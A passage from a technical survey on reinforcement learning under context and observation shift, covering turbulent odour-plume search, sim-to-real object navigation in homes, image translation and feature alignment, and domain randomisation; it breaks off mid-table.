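If the two contexts are encoded as −1 and +1, the adapter outputs 0, which represents neither context and which the expert was not trained on. If the agent still walks to one end, it earns −3 points on average instead of the 3 it could have earned by sensing first. PEARL has a similar weakness in its first episode, because it acts on a sampled guess and the best policy for any single guess doesn't use the sensor.

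SPARC and RMA largely avoid the problem because cars and legged robots keep producing evidence about their context as they move. DALI's theory assumes that the policy explores enough to make contexts distinguishable, and Röder and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when rewards are rare. Smirnov and colleagues advise researchers to measure how much inferring the context could help, using data from the policy they intend to use.

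One remedy is to reward information explicitly, as C-IDS does. VariBAD and RL² train the policy on the total return it collects while still uncertain about the context, so it can learn to probe when probing increases that return. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) instead separates probing from the task. Its agent first uses a small number of test actions to look for a change in the dynamics that its current policy does not reveal. It does this before it learns which task it will face, then decides for each task whether to act or abstain.

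### Contexts outside the training range

Zintgraf and colleagues expected two problems when a context lies outside the training distribution. The estimator may infer the wrong context, and the policy may respond poorly to an unfamiliar estimate. The racing results suggest that the second problem can cause failures by itself. At Rallycross, the policy that was given the true context, and so made no estimation errors, finished with every familiar car but only 85% of the unfamiliar ones.

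Kumar and colleagues recommend that training cover the range of situations the robot will meet. Their simulated test went only slightly beyond training, raising the maximum load from 6 kg to 7 kg and the maximum friction from 4.5 to 6.0. The real robot also handled some surfaces that were not in the simulator, including mattresses and sand, but it managed the stairs on a hiking trail in only 70% of trials. Training with a wide range of simulated friction and terrain may prepare a robot for many real surfaces, even if the simulator does not include each one.

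If a model predicts the next observation, large prediction errors could serve as a warning that the context may be unfamiliar. Zintgraf and colleagues suggested using VariBAD's predictor this way but did not test it. The warning wouldn't specify how the policy should act, and the researchers expected that both the estimator and the policy might need further training.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) takes that route for walking robots. It criticises RMA-style estimators for learning correlations between histories and privileged information without a model that predicts how the robot will move. Its method trains such a model together with the policy in a single stage, then adapts the policy to a particular robot's dynamics, which may lie outside the original range. This adaptation needs data from the new conditions, whereas SPARC and RMA keep their weights fixed and adjust only through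 their estimates. Some search agents even update their weights during the search.

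## Following a smell to its source: when wind changes what the agent senses

An agent that follows a smell outdoors gets far less evidence than one that drives a car, because it detects nothing for most of the search. It has to work out where the source is from a few brief whiffs. How it should interpret a whiff depends on the wind, which it may know little about. Moths solve this problem to find mates, mosquitoes solve it to find hosts, and robots that solve it could find gas leaks or explosives.

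### Why a smell is hard to follow

Where a chemical spreads smoothly, its concentration rises steadily towards the source, and bacteria can find the source by climbing this gradient. Turbulence, the irregular swirling of air or water, stretches and folds an odour into thin filaments with clean air between them. In a review of search methods, Celani and Panizon (2024) describe the signal as bursts of odour and periods of clean air, both of widely varying length. Tens of metres from the source, a fixed point may go tens of seconds without a detectable rise in concentration, according to Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*. The gradient at any moment mostly reflects the shape of the nearest filament. The average gradient would be a better guide, but it takes too long to measure, according to Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues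 (2025) in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*.

In the POMDP for this search, the hidden state is the agent's position relative to the source. Many models reduce the observation to whether the odor concentration exceeds a threshold. A reading below the threshold is ambiguous because there is clean air between the plume's filaments as well as outside the plume, so the agent has to use its history.

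### How the wind changes the evidence

The 2022 work of Heinonen and colleagues uses a simple formula for the expected number of detections in one step:

h = (s/r) · exp(Vx/2D − r/λ)

Here r is the agent's distance from the source in grid cells, and x is its distance downwind of the source (negative if upwind). The source strength is s, the mean wind speed is V, and D measures how strongly turbulence spreads the odour. The length λ depends on V, D and how long the odour lasts. The probability of a detection is 1 − e^(−h).

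The researchers also considered steadier air, with twice the wind speed and half the spreading, and more turbulent air, with half the wind speed and twice the spreading. With their parameters, and an odour that lasts equally long in each case, the formula gives these detection probabilities:

| Agent's position | Steadier air | Reference air | More turbulent air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cells downwind of the source | 10.4% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
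| 20 cells downwind and 10 to the side | below 0.001% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 5 cells upwind of the source | practically 0 | 0.002% | 3.6% |

Directly downwind of the source, the three kinds of air are hard to tell apart. But a detection in the reference air almost guarantees that the source is upwind, while in the more turbulent air the agent may already have passed it. The 2025 simulations by Heinonen and colleagues show the same pattern in a more realistic flow. In strong wind, the region where detections are likely is a narrow cone that starts at the source. As the wind weakens, the region becomes egg-shaped and extends upwind of the source, and without a mean wind it becomes a circle.

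The state of the air is therefore a context that changes the observation function. It also changes the best way to search. *Optimal trajectories for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, a 2024 study, found that the best paths depend strongly on the strength of the mean wind, and that in strong wind the agent should zigzag upwind.

### A policy with a clock and a wind estimate

Many search methods give the agent the direction of the mean wind. A real agent has to estimate it from local gusts, which can point in almost any direction when the turbulence is as strong as the mean wind. Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, trained a policy for these conditions. The agent has no map or compass, and its state is only k, the number of steps since its last detection. It can move one cell upwind, downwind, or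 left or right across the wind, relative to its current estimate of the wind direction.

The agent updates this estimate Ū at every step from the wind u that it measures where it is:

Ū ← (1 − α) Ū + α u, with α = 1 − e^(−1/τ_w)

The wind-memory time τ_w sets how quickly old measurements lose weight in the estimate of wind direction. With τ_w = 1, the latest measurement has a weight of 63%, so the estimate changes with every gust. With τ_w = 100, its weight is 1%, and the estimate stays close to the mean direction but responds slowly when the wind shifts.

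The agent loses 0.002 at each step and gains 1 when it reaches the source, and the discount factor γ is 0.998. A search that succeeds after T steps therefore has a return of

2 · 0.998^T − 1

which is 0.81 for 50 steps and 0.34 for 200. An agent that hasn't found the source after 500 steps fails and scores −0.63. Even a search that succeeds at the last moment scores about −0.26, so the reward favours reliability as well as speed.

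Because k takes only 500 values and there are four actions, the whole policy fits in a table of 2,000 numbers. Each number Q(k, a) estimates the return from taking action a when the last detection was k steps ago. Tabular Q-learning corrects the entry after every step:

Q(k, a) ← Q(k, a) + η [r + γ max_a′ Q(k′, a′) − Q(k, a)]

where r is the reward, k′ is the new state and η is the learning rate. During training the agent sometimes acts at random, and afterwards it always takes the action with the highest value. Piro and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 episodes, with 256 agents searching in parallel. The air came from a numerical solution of the equations of fluid flow in two dimensions. Every search began at a detection, so the policy had to keep or regain contact with a plume but never had to find one from far away. The tests used separate stretches of simulated flow with the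 same mean wind.

In mild wind, with a mean speed equal to the typical size of the turbulent fluctuations, the learned policies found the source in about 90% of searches. The researchers compared them with cast-and-surge, a rule modelled on flying insects that moves upwind after a detection and otherwise sweeps from side to side in widening zigzags. Cast-and-surge succeeded in only 50% to 70% of searches, even though the researchers tuned the angle of its sweeps for each wind memory. Its successful searches were about as fast as those of the learned policies, so learning mainly helped the agent recover a lost plume. Cast-and-surge often failed when it started upwind of the source, probably because it has no downwind move. In wind twice as strong, the learned policies succeeded in at least 93% of searches and cast-and-surge in about 80%.

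The length of the agent's wind memory hardly affected the success rate in mild wind, but it changed the route. With a memory of 100, the agent made broad sweeps across the wind and periodically turned back downwind. With a memory of 1, it wandered irregularly, because each gust changed the direction of its next move.

Without a mean wind, the length of the memory mattered much more. Policies with a memory of about 3 to 7 steps did best and beat a search in expanding spirals. Those with the longest memories did worse than the spiral. A long memory averages many unrelated gusts into an arbitrary direction, which the agent follows out of the plume. With a very short memory, the agent turns too often to use the brief periods when the flow keeps its direction. The best memory length was close to the time over which detections at one place remain correlated, about 7 steps. A designer who doesn't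 know what the air will be like therefore can't choose the best length in advance. Piro and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn it during the search, but they did not try this.

### Changing the filter and leaving the weather alone

The same researchers tested each policy, without retraining, with wind memories other than the one it had trained with. Their results form a matrix with a row for each training memory and a column for each test memory. Each entry is the policy's average reward with the test memory divided by its average reward with the training memory, so the diagonal entries are all 1.

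Along a row, the air, the plume and the table of learned values all stay the same. Only the agent's filter differs, so the same gusts in the same place produce a different wind estimate. This isolates observation shift, whereas a real change of weather would also alter where and how often the agent detects the odour. (The estimate affects this policy only by setting the directions of its actions, so one could also describe the shift as a change in what the actions do.)

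In mild wind, the reward fell whether the filter's memory at test time was shorter or longer than in training. Policies kept most of the reward when the two memories were close, and lost most when one was 1 and the other 100. Policies trained with either of these two filters find the source about equally often, so the loss comes from combining a policy with a filter it did not train with.

Suppose the agent picks the same wind-relative action 25 times in a row. If its wind estimate is steady, it travels 25 cells in a straight line. If the estimate pointed in a new random direction at every step, the agent would typically end up only about 5 cells away. A policy trained with a memory of 1 uses this scattering to explore the area around its last detection. With a memory of 100, the same choices would take the agent far from there. Conversely, a policy that has learned long sweeps needs a steady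 direction, and a filter that follows every gust would break up the sweeps.

In strong wind, almost every entry of the matrix was close to 1, except in the row for policies trained with a memory of 1. The mean wind is then much larger than the gusts, so most filters give nearly the same estimate, and switching between them barely changes the observation. A robot could face the same kind of shift with its software unchanged if its wind sensor responded more slowly than the simulated one.

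### Bayesian search with a mistaken plume model

A Bayesian searcher needs an explicit plume model to update its belief about where the source is. The model gives the probability of a detection at each position, so the absence of a smell is also evidence, and the agent can search for a plume it has not yet entered. However, the model may be wrong.

In 2022, Heinonen and colleagues tested this with agents whose model always described the reference air. The team used a POMDP solver to compute a near-optimal policy for that air and compared it with simpler rules. Infotaxis chooses the move with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the source. Space-aware infotaxis also accounts for the expected distance to the source. QMDP, as in the detector grid, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. The agents started 49 moves from the source, and the table shows the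 average number of steps they took beyond this minimum.

| Policy | Reference air (model correct) | Steadier air | More turbulent air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 39.1 | 91.2 | 349.1 |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 43.8 | 79.6 | 179.4 |
| Infotaxis | 75.5 | 120.1 | 174.5 |
| QMDP | 97.9 | 231.4 | 1,852.1 |

The near-optimal policy performed best when the model was right, but took twice as long as infotaxis in the more turbulent air. There, it failed to reach the source within 10,000 steps 2.6% of the time, up from 0.005%.

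The detection probabilities given earlier suggest a reason. Suppose an agent overshoots the source and detects the odour five cells upwind of it. Under the agent's model, a detection is about 4,300 times as likely 20 cells downwind of the source as at this position, so the agent practically rules out its true position. In the more turbulent air, the correct ratio is about 2. Even when the model was right, the rare failures seemed to happen when the agent detected the odour where the model made this very improbable, and then became trapped. More turbulent air makes such detections common. Infotaxis suffers less because it keeps collecting evidence instead of heading for the place its belief favours.

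The researchers suggest planning for more turbulent air when the conditions are unknown, because underestimating turbulence hurts performance more than overestimating it. They base this advice on one starting point and two wrong models. Planning for more turbulence still lengthened the search in steadier air, where the near-optimal policy took more than twice as many extra steps as in the air it was designed for.

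The 2025 study examines a different mistake. There the plume model has the right detection probability at every position, taken from a simulation of turbulence, but treats successive observations as independent. In real air, one filament can cause several detections in a row. Suppose a detection is twice as likely at one position as at another. Three independent detections would change even odds to 8 to 1, but three detections of one filament may justify little more than 2 to 1. For an agent that stays in one place, Heinonen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the time it needs to estimate its position. When successive observations have a positive correlation ρ, the bound grows by a factor of

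(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

which is 3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 9 for 0.8.

Despite this mistake, the near-optimal policies still beat every version of infotaxis in strong wind. Wind carries filaments past the agent quickly, so successive observations are less correlated. Some searches in strong wind were even faster than they would have been with independent detections, apparently because the plume's large-scale structure guided agents towards its centreline. Without a mean wind, the best version of infotaxis beat the near-optimal policies at all five correlation strengths tested.

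Adding the correlation between consecutive observations to the model typically shortened the excess search time by 5% to 15%, but this was not enough to beat infotaxis when there was no mean wind. Agents that ignored correlations failed more often when they took several measurements per move, because many near-copies of one observation made them confident about the wrong location.

### Learned policies in air they did not train in

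A policy learned by trial and error has no explicit plume model, but what it learns still depends on the wind it trained in. Piro and colleagues tested this by training policies in mild or strong wind and then switching them to the other. Policies trained in mild wind kept their reward in strong wind, whatever the length of their wind memory. When policies trained in strong wind were moved to mild wind, those with a memory of 10 or more lost a substantial part of their reward, while those with a memory of 5 or less coped better. In strong wind, a long memory gives an almost perfect estimate of the wind's direction, and a policy that has learned to depend on that estimate does badly when it becomes unreliable. They recommend training in the harder conditions, which agrees with the advice for Bayesian agents.

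Two details limit this result. The agent moved twice as fast in the strong-wind simulation, so wind was not the only difference between the simulations. The researchers also compared each policy's reward in the new wind with its reward in the wind it had trained in. Strong wind makes the task easier, so a policy trained in mild wind could earn the same reward in strong wind and still do worse than one trained there.

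*Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* (Rando, James and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that summarises its recent detections by how strong the odour was and what fraction of the time it was present. If the agent has detected nothing within its memory, it switches to a recovery strategy. An agent with too short a memory starts its recovery during ordinary gaps between odour filaments, while one with too long a memory notices too late that it has left the plume. When the recovery strategy was to retrace the agent's steps, 79% of agents reached the source with a memory of 1 step, 95% with 20 steps and 94% with 50.

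Memory can matter even more in other flows. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, trained recurrent networks in the swirling wake behind a cylinder. In one flow, increasing the memory from 5 to 10 observations raised the success rate from 0.2% to 84.7%.

Since the best memory length depends on the plume, Rando and colleagues let the agent set its memory to the length of the most recent gap between detections. This is a simple form of context inference. It worked almost as well as the best fixed memory in the training plume and requires no advance knowledge of a new plume.

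They then tested agents trained in that plume, without retraining, in the same plume and five others. One of the new plumes was sparser because the agent's sensor was less sensitive. Two were close to the ground, where plumes are smaller and fluctuate less, and two came from simulations of different flows. Performance fell in the new plumes, but most agents with a good recovery strategy still found the source. In the sparsest plume, 91% of the agents that had learned their own recovery strategy found it, by routes less than twice as long as the shortest path. This strategy, which mostly swept across the wind, also had the highest reward in the other plumes away from the ground. Near the ground, a fixed strategy of circling the last detection did better.

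These are good results for a single training plume, but they cover only part of what wind can change. The tests changed the odour signal, but the agents always knew the mean wind direction. All the agents compared across plumes also adjusted their memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed.

Another approach is to keep training as conditions change. France and Daescu (2026) designed a network for this in *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks*. It adds a layer when learning stalls, removes connections that carry little weight and freezes layers that have stopped changing, so that new learning doesn't overwrite them. In a simulated plume, the best version reached the source in 98% of evaluation searches during training and in 94% of 100 further searches with new random conditions. In all six failures, the agent ran out of time while following the plume.

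The simulator used the same wind settings throughout, so these searches tested the network on new plumes in a familiar kind of wind. Under these same settings, continued training lowered the network's success rate to 68%, after it had grown to four layers and the last round of pruning had left less than 10% of its weights.

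## Finding objects in real homes: why a policy lost most of its success outside simulation

A household robot that learned to search in a simulator faces observation shift in a real home, because its camera images look different from those it trained on. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022, published in *Science Robotics* in 2023), Gervet, Chintala and colleagues measured how much this shift reduces success. Researchers had already proposed hundreds of methods for this kind of search, but had tested them mostly in simulation.

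### Sixty searches in six homes

The robot starts somewhere in an unfamiliar home and receives the category of object to find: chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, TV or bed. At each step it gets a colour image, a depth image and an estimate of its own position. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A search succeeds if the robot stops within a metre of an object of the right category after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions.

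Gervet and colleagues compared three methods on Stretch, a light mobile robot made by Hello Robot. The robot used its laser scanner only to estimate its position and detect collisions.

The end-to-end policy is a recurrent network that turns the images, the position and the target category directly into the next action. It learned in the Habitat simulator by copying 80,000 searches in which people controlled the robot.

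In the modular method, a detector trained on ordinary photographs labels the objects in each image, and the depth image shows where to put those labels on a top-down map with 5 cm cells. A policy trained by reinforcement learning uses the map to choose where to explore, and a conventional path planner guides the robot there. Once the target appears on the map, the robot heads for it.

The classical method uses the same map and planner but always explores the nearest unexplored area, whatever the target is.

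| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% (14 of 60) |
| Modular | 81% | 90% (54 of 60) |
| Classical | 78% | 80% (48 of 60) |

The two end-to-end figures come from different versions of the policy. The version that scored 77% in simulation found nothing in ten searches of a real home, so the researchers tested another version, which had scored 48% in simulation, in all six homes. Its success rate fell by about half. That is still far more than chance would explain, since the 95% confidence interval for its real-home success rate is about 14% to 35%, entirely below 48%. This version often had the target in view but failed to stop beside it, or kept returning to rooms it had already searched.

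The modular method's lead over the classical one is less certain. In ten of the 60 searches, exactly one of the two methods succeeded, and in eight of those it was the modular method. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

The modular method did better in real homes partly because the simulator created problems of its own. Flaws in the scanned homes made some objects unrecognisable, and detection errors caused failures in 10.1% of simulated episodes. A further 5.5% failed because the simulator's model of the floor contained passages too narrow for the planner. In the real homes, neither problem caused a single failure. Five of the six failures there came from the depth camera, whose noise could close a doorway on the map and which could mistake a reflection in a mirror for a second bed. The simulator assumed perfect depth. (The simulated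 score of 81% also includes a correction. Gervet and colleagues counted 157 of the 1,093 episodes as successes because the robot had reached an object of the right category that nobody had labelled. Without these, the score is 67%.)

### Why the map transferred and the pixels did not

Testing the detectors alone showed how different the simulated and real images were. The detectors were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detector trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. One trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and only 0.10 on real ones.

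An end-to-end policy has to interpret such images at every step, so small errors accumulate. Suppose the policy misreads an image and makes a mistake it can't recover from in 0.1% of steps in simulation and 1% of steps in a real home. Over 100 steps, its chance of avoiding all such mistakes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, in simulation and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in the home. Real errors aren't independent, and the policy can recover from some of them, but the example shows how a small loss of accuracy per image can make a long search likely to fail.

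In both simulation and reality, the top-down map shows a couch as a patch of cells marked "couch". It does not record the fabric, lighting or rendering quality. In the notation of the first section, the observation function O_c(o | s′, a) changes greatly between the two domains when o is an image, and much less when o is a map. In a real home, the exploration policy therefore receives inputs similar to those in its training, as long as the detector and the depth camera work well enough to build the map.

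Separate modules also let developers train the exploration policy in simulation, then swap in a detector trained on real photographs. An end-to-end policy learns to work with a particular detector and camera, so changing either creates a new domain shift.

### Better in simulation, worse in the home

To choose the end-to-end version for the large test, Gervet and colleagues scanned one of the homes, built a replica in the simulator, and ran four versions on the same ten searches in the home and the replica.

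| Policy | Camera settings in training | Detector trained on | Policy trained by | Simulated benchmark | Replica of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benchmark's | simulated images | copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | robot's | simulated images | copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | robot's | real images | copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 |
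| 4 | robot's | real images | copying only | 0.48 | 0.50 | 3 of 10 |

Each change lowered the score in simulation, but none lowered it in the home. The researchers conclude that the choices that helped in simulation, including the final stage of reinforcement learning, had overfitted the policy to it. The replica scores support part of this argument. They closely match the benchmark scores, so the home itself was not unusually hard.

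The real-world scores are too few to rank the policies reliably. If policies 1 and 4 were equally good and had three successes between them, one policy would have all three in 21% of cases. The case against reinforcement learning rests on one success versus three. The case against training the detector in simulation is stronger because the detector scores also support it.

A common way to measure whether a simulator predicts real results is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. If method i has success rate s_i in simulation and r_i in reality, with averages s̄ and r̄ over all methods, then

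SRCC = Σ_i (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √[Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² · Σ_i (r_i − r̄)²]

A sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) near 1 means that methods that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. Kadian and colleagues tested nine policies for reaching a given position, in a laboratory room and in a scanned replica of it, and found an SRCC for success of only 0.18. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, while the real robot stopped, and the policies had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. Turning it off raised the SRCC to 0.844. For other robot tasks, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a similar rise in SRCC, from −0.475 with a standard benchmark to 0.895 with simulations that matched the real set-up.

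The formula gives −0.91 for the four end-to-end policies when applied to the home and its replica. Adding the modular and classical methods, which each scored 0.80 in the replica and 9 of 10 in the home, changes the result to 0.41. With so few methods, even the sign of the result depends on which ones are included.

Gervet and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which they describe as the correlation between the outcomes of individual episodes in the replica and the home, calculated separately for each policy. But policies 1 and 2 failed every real search, and a correlation is undefined when one of its variables never changes. The values reported for them, 0.20 and 0.30, equal the share of episodes with the same outcome in both places. The reported value for the modular method is 0.70. If this is also a share, the method failed on different searches in the replica and the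 home. The simulator then predicted the method's overall success well, but not which searches would fail.

A correlation also does not measure how much real success a wrong ranking could lose. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. For the four end-to-end policies, the result is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3)/4 = 0.275, so a developer who trusted the simulator's ranking could easily lose more than 20 percentage points of real success.

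### Translating images between domains

Developers who want to keep an image-based policy can try to make simulated and real images look alike. Most of the early work on this used robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. *RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) started from a policy that grasped objects in 95% of simulated attempts but only 21% of real ones. Randomising colours and textures in the simulator raised the real-world success rate to 37%.

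They then trained a network to turn simulated images into realistic ones, which they could use to train the policy. The usual method is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator translates the images and a discriminator classifies images as translated or real. Training the two against each other improves both, and requires no matching pairs of simulated and real images. However, the generator is trained only to produce images that look real, so it may add or delete objects. Policies trained on such images succeeded in 29% of real grasps.

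CycleGAN adds a second generator, which translates back. If G turns simulated images into realistic ones and F does the reverse, training also requires

F(G(x)) ≈ x

for a simulated image x. This discourages G from losing an object that F would have to restore, and success rose to 61%. There are still loopholes, because G can hide the missing information in faint patterns or change the scene in a way that F has learned to undo.

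RL-CycleGAN closes some of them by using the task itself. It trains networks to estimate the value Q of each grasp, and requires that value to be about the same for the original image, its translation and the image translated back. Changing the bin's colour doesn't affect a grasp's value, but deleting the object does. This version reached 70% with generators trained on 580,000 recorded real attempts. In further tests, 5,000 recorded attempts were enough for 75% when the grasping policy also learned from them.

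Real images can also be translated into simulated ones. Rao and colleagues describe RCAN, which trains a network to turn randomised simulator images into a single plain style. On the robot, the network converts camera images to that style too, and the policy receives only the converted images. RCAN reached 70% success without training on any real images. Its developers had to choose what to randomise, and the robot has to run the network at every step.

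Neither method corrects errors in the simulated physics, and what works for a bin may not work for a house. Gervet and colleagues considered it an open problem whether randomised images could prepare a policy for whole homes. End-to-end policies trained in generated houses did later transfer, as the next section describes.

### Aligned features and wrong base rates

An alternative to translating images is to align the features that a network computes from them. A discriminator learns to classify images as simulated or real from these features, while the network learns to produce features that make the two indistinguishable. Rao and colleagues report that GraspGAN, an earlier grasping system, combined feature alignment with image translation and succeeded in 63% of grasps.

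The idea is that features common to both domains must describe the scene and not the rendering. But matching the overall distribution of features can force errors if the domains differ in how often things occur. Suppose a robot is looking for a mug, and the feature is a single number z, which is 1 for "mug" and 0 for "no mug". Half the simulated images show a mug, and the network labels every simulated image correctly. In real homes, only 10 images in 100 show a mug.

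Perfect alignment requires z to be 1 equally often in both domains, so the network has to set z = 1 for 50 of the 100 real images. At least 40 of those contain no mug. A policy that learned in simulation to act on z will therefore drive towards a mug that doesn't exist at least four out of every five times that z = 1. A detector with no alignment that misses two of the ten mugs and raises nine false alarms makes 11 errors in 100 images, while the aligned network makes at least 40.

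The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let p_S and p_R be the shares of simulated and real images that show the target, and let e_S and e_R be the error rates of a network that decides from aligned features. It must report the target at the same rate in both domains, and that rate can differ from the true share by no more than the error rate. Therefore

e_S + e_R ≥ |p_S − p_R|

which is 0.4 in the example. This is prior shift causing trouble for a method designed to remove observation shift. A developer who knew the real rates could reweight the simulated images to match, but the rates depend on the home and on where the policy points the camera.

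Equal rates don't guarantee correct answers either. If mugs appear in half the images of both domains, a network could give real images with mugs the features of simulated images without them, and vice versa. The distributions would match perfectly, but every real answer would be wrong, as with the reversed mats in the two-room search. Alignment also needs a constraint that ties the features to their meaning, such as a few labelled real images or the grasp values in RL-CycleGAN.

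### What a map leaves out

A semantic map avoids this problem because its cells have fixed meanings, which come from a detector trained on labelled photographs. However, the designer has to decide in advance what information the policy will receive. Gervet and colleagues' map has a layer for each object category, plus layers for obstacles, explored space and the robot's present and past positions. It merges all heights, so a mug on a shelf and a mug on the floor below it end up in the same cell. It also doesn't record colour, so the robot can't search for "the red mug", nor can it search for a category that has no layer.

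Whether lost information matters depends on the task. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced the obstacle layer of such a map with one that recorded heights, and success in simulation fell from 78.3% to 75.1%. They suggest that the richer map was harder to learn from, and that most of their searches took place on one floor, where height adds little. A flat map fails badly on stairs because it draws two floors on top of each other.

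Detection errors can also persist on the map. In Gervet and colleagues' system, the robot stops exploring as soon as any cell contains the target, so one false detection can end a search in the wrong place. The map keeps unfamiliar pixels from reaching the exploration policy, but the detector still has to interpret them.

### Which parts of a modular system matter

Wang and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, examined the parts of a modular system one at a time in October 2025. All their tests were in simulation, mostly in scanned homes from the Gibson dataset. The table shows some of the design changes they tested there. It includes SPL, a standard measure that rewards short routes as well as success. A failed search scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. SPL is the average over all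 searches.

| Part | Change | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | detector fine-tuned on Gibson images | 77.7% → 83.8% | 40.9% → 47.6% |
| Policy | newer network type (transformer) | 83.7% → 83.8% | 43.3% → 43.3% |
| Policy | goals anywhere on the map, not only at its corners | 83.8% → 84.4% | 43.3% → 48.2% |
| Policy | reward for getting closer to the target | 83.8% → 85.2% | 43.3% → 45.8% |
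| Added at test time | routine for escaping when stuck | 81.3% → 84.4% | 47.3% → 48.2% |
| Added at test time | keeping a goal until the robot reaches it or has clearly failed to | 83.8% → 85.3% | 43.3% → 47.5% |

The first row comes from a system with no learned exploration policy, which heads for randomly chosen corners of the map. With the best detector, it succeeded in 83.8% of searches, while the system with a learned policy that the researchers compared with earlier work succeeded in 84.4%. Learning where beds and toilets usually are in homes therefore added almost nothing on this benchmark, and less than the escape routine, a few lines of code that make the robot turn when it keeps hitting something.

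Five robotics researchers also controlled the simulated robot on a representative subset of the searches, using the same images and actions. They succeeded 98.0% of the time with an SPL of 53.3%. Errors in recognising objects may explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues examined 120 failures of their systems and found that 68 were detection errors, most often a bed mistaken for a sofa.

Fine-tuning the detector on Gibson helped because the tests also used Gibson. For a robot in a real home, the detector scores from Gervet and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on Gibson could make the detector much worse, and that it should be fine-tuned on images of real rooms instead.

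Zhai, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis for multi-floor buildings in *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation*. Giving their system the true object labels raised its simulated success from 65.8% to 80.6%. A learned rule for changing floors did no better than exploring each floor completely before leaving it (79.4% against 80.1%, both with true labels). The difficulty in changing floors was climbing the stairs. When the simulator moved the robot directly to the next floor, success rose by 6 to 7 points under either rule.

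### Newer tests on real robots

Later tests confirm that maps help, but few match the 90% success rate reported in 2022. *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) came close, reporting 88% success across a home and an office for a modular system that searched for an object shown in a photograph.

In *Multi-Object Navigation in real environments using hybrid policies*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a harder task, finding three coloured cylinders in a fixed order. The end-to-end policy that had won a 2021 competition completed 30% of ten searches in a scanned replica of the building and none in the building itself. A system that used a map to explore transferred better, completing 50% in the replica and 20% in the building. Its detector, trained only on simulated images, sometimes mistook other objects for targets.

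In November 2026, Chua, Scicluna and Paul reported 66 searches by Spot, a four-legged robot, on a university floor (*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*). Their system uses general-purpose vision models and estimates what kind of room lies ahead from the objects in view. When it is looking for a fridge, it treats lockers and desks as weak evidence and a kitchen as strong evidence. It succeeded in 45.5% of searches, compared with 53.9% in earlier simulations. The gap could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the real figure runs from about 34% to 57%. The buildings and targets also differed between the two sets of searches.

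Fifteen of the 36 failures were false detections, and 14 were searches that ran out of time, nearly all for small or medium-sized objects. Spot found large objects in 75% of searches for them but never found a whiteboard marker. The marker could be in any room, so nothing Spot saw made one direction look better than another. Twice, the depth camera failed to register a glass wall, the planner plotted a path through it, and an operator had to stop the robot. Mirrors and glass are still a problem for maps four years after Gervet and colleagues identified depth errors as the main cause of failure.

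A test by Zhai and colleagues shows how much can depend on the detector alone. Their wheeled robot searched an office for targets that included a robotic arm and a black box. With its original detector, it succeeded in 2 of 15 searches, and in four of the failures the target was in view at the start. After they fine-tuned the detector on images from a digital reconstruction of the same office, the robot succeeded in all 15. The fine-tuning was domain adaptation to one known place, so the second test was no longer zero-shot. It also required someone to scan the office beforehand, and a robot in a new building can't rely on having such a scan. Some search agents can instead update their weights during the search, as a later section describes.

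## Object search trained in generated houses: what randomisation must vary

If nobody can scan a home before the robot arrives, a developer can train the policy in so many different houses that a new one is less likely to differ much from all of them. Programs can now generate thousands of such houses, but the designer still has to decide what varies and what stays the same. That choice may affect whether an image-based policy avoids the drop described in the previous section, from 77% success in simulation to 23% in real homes.

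### The average house and the worst house

In domain randomisation, the designer chooses a distribution ν over contexts, and the simulator draws a new context from it before each training episode. The aim is the policy with the highest mean return:

π_mean = argmax_π Σ_c ν(c) · J_c(π)

Here J_c(π) is the expected return of policy π in context c. A more cautious designer could instead maximise the return in the worst context, as Bovy and colleagues do:

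π_worst = argmax_π min_c J_c(π)

Suppose a robot in the hall of a house needs something from the kitchen. The kitchen is in the left wing in 80% of training houses and in the right wing in the others, and the hall looks the same in either case. After visiting the wrong wing, the robot returns to the hall. The table shows how many wings it visits on average.

| Policy | Kitchen on the left | Kitchen on the right | Average in training |
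|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, best on average | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
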